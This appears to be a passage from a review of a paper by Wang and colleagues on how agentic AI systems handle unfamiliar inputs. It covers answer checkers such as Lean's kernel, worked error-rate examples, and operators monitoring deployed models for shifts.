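Wang and colleagues look for robustness in the whole system around a model. By their definition, an agentic system diagnoses whether and how an input is unfamiliar, chooses between ways of responding, can use outside resources, and checks its answer, trying again if necessary. The possible responses must include one that adjusts the model and one that doesn't. A system that looks something up before every answer doesn't qualify, because it makes no choice and checks nothing. They admit that many existing systems don't meet the definition.

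One proposed limit on what adjusting a model can achieve is the "parameter coverage ceiling". Questions that depend on facts the model has never received would lie beyond it, as would calculations that need more precision than the model's weights can provide. The argument for this ceiling is only a sketch. The part about facts is hard to dispute, but the part about calculation looks weaker now that some models can do long multiplication accurately by reasoning at length.

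Outside resources can only add to what a system is able to handle. Wang and colleagues state this as a proposition and call it tautological. The proposition counts an input as one the system is able to handle if *some* sequence of lookups and tool calls would handle it, but doesn't show that the system will choose that sequence. Wang and colleagues concede that reliable components don't guarantee a reliable system.

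Diagnosing a shift is a particular weakness, because a system can notice an unfamiliar image but can't detect every shift from the input. Concept shift, for example, can leave the inputs looking the same. Abstaining when confidence is low has a related problem. Even if 99% of a model's answers above some confidence level were right on familiar data, that figure may be quite different after a shift.

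A sound checker gives a much stronger guarantee. Because it accepts only correct answers, the system never gives a wrong one, however unfamiliar the problem, although it may give none. The kernel of the proof language Lean is such a checker for mathematics. Most checkers are less dependable. Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 unfamiliar problems, and a checker accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. The system then gives 406 answers, of which 6 (1.5%) are wrong. If the checker is also less accurate on unfamiliar problems and accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 180 of the system's 580 answers (31%) are wrong.

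The system therefore relies on the checker being correct instead of the model, which is progress if the checker is simpler. Researchers can prove a small proof checker correct, or test it with deliberately wrong answers. Someone must also specify the task correctly, since a checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Such a system can include any large model. But many tasks, such as finding a tumour on a slide, have no practical and reliable checker.

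When there is no checker, the system can gather information, and the impossibility proof no longer applies. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the source of that information, and the system has to detect when to query it.

### Monitoring after release

Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list the possible shifts in advance. A guarantee for a fixed class of shifts can't cover every shift in such a deployment. Operators of large models can instead treat robustness as continual monitoring, where they keep measuring errors and retrain, restrict or withdraw the model when something changes.

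Monitoring doesn't require a theory of the shift, but it takes time to reveal a rise in mistakes. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a day and reviewers check a random 100 of them. Normally 2% are wrong, so the reviewers find about two mistakes a day. After a shift, 4% are wrong and they find about four, but even without a shift they would find at least four on roughly one day in seven. After ten days they have found about 40 mistakes instead of 20, which is clear evidence of a change, but by then the model has made about 2,000 extra mistakes.

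Operators can monitor a model of any size or design, and they can test the reviewers by planting known errors among the answers. But monitoring isn't robustness by construction, because it limits how long a failure lasts without preventing the first one. It may be enough for film recommendations, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but someone has to catch a wrong drug dose before the patient takes it.
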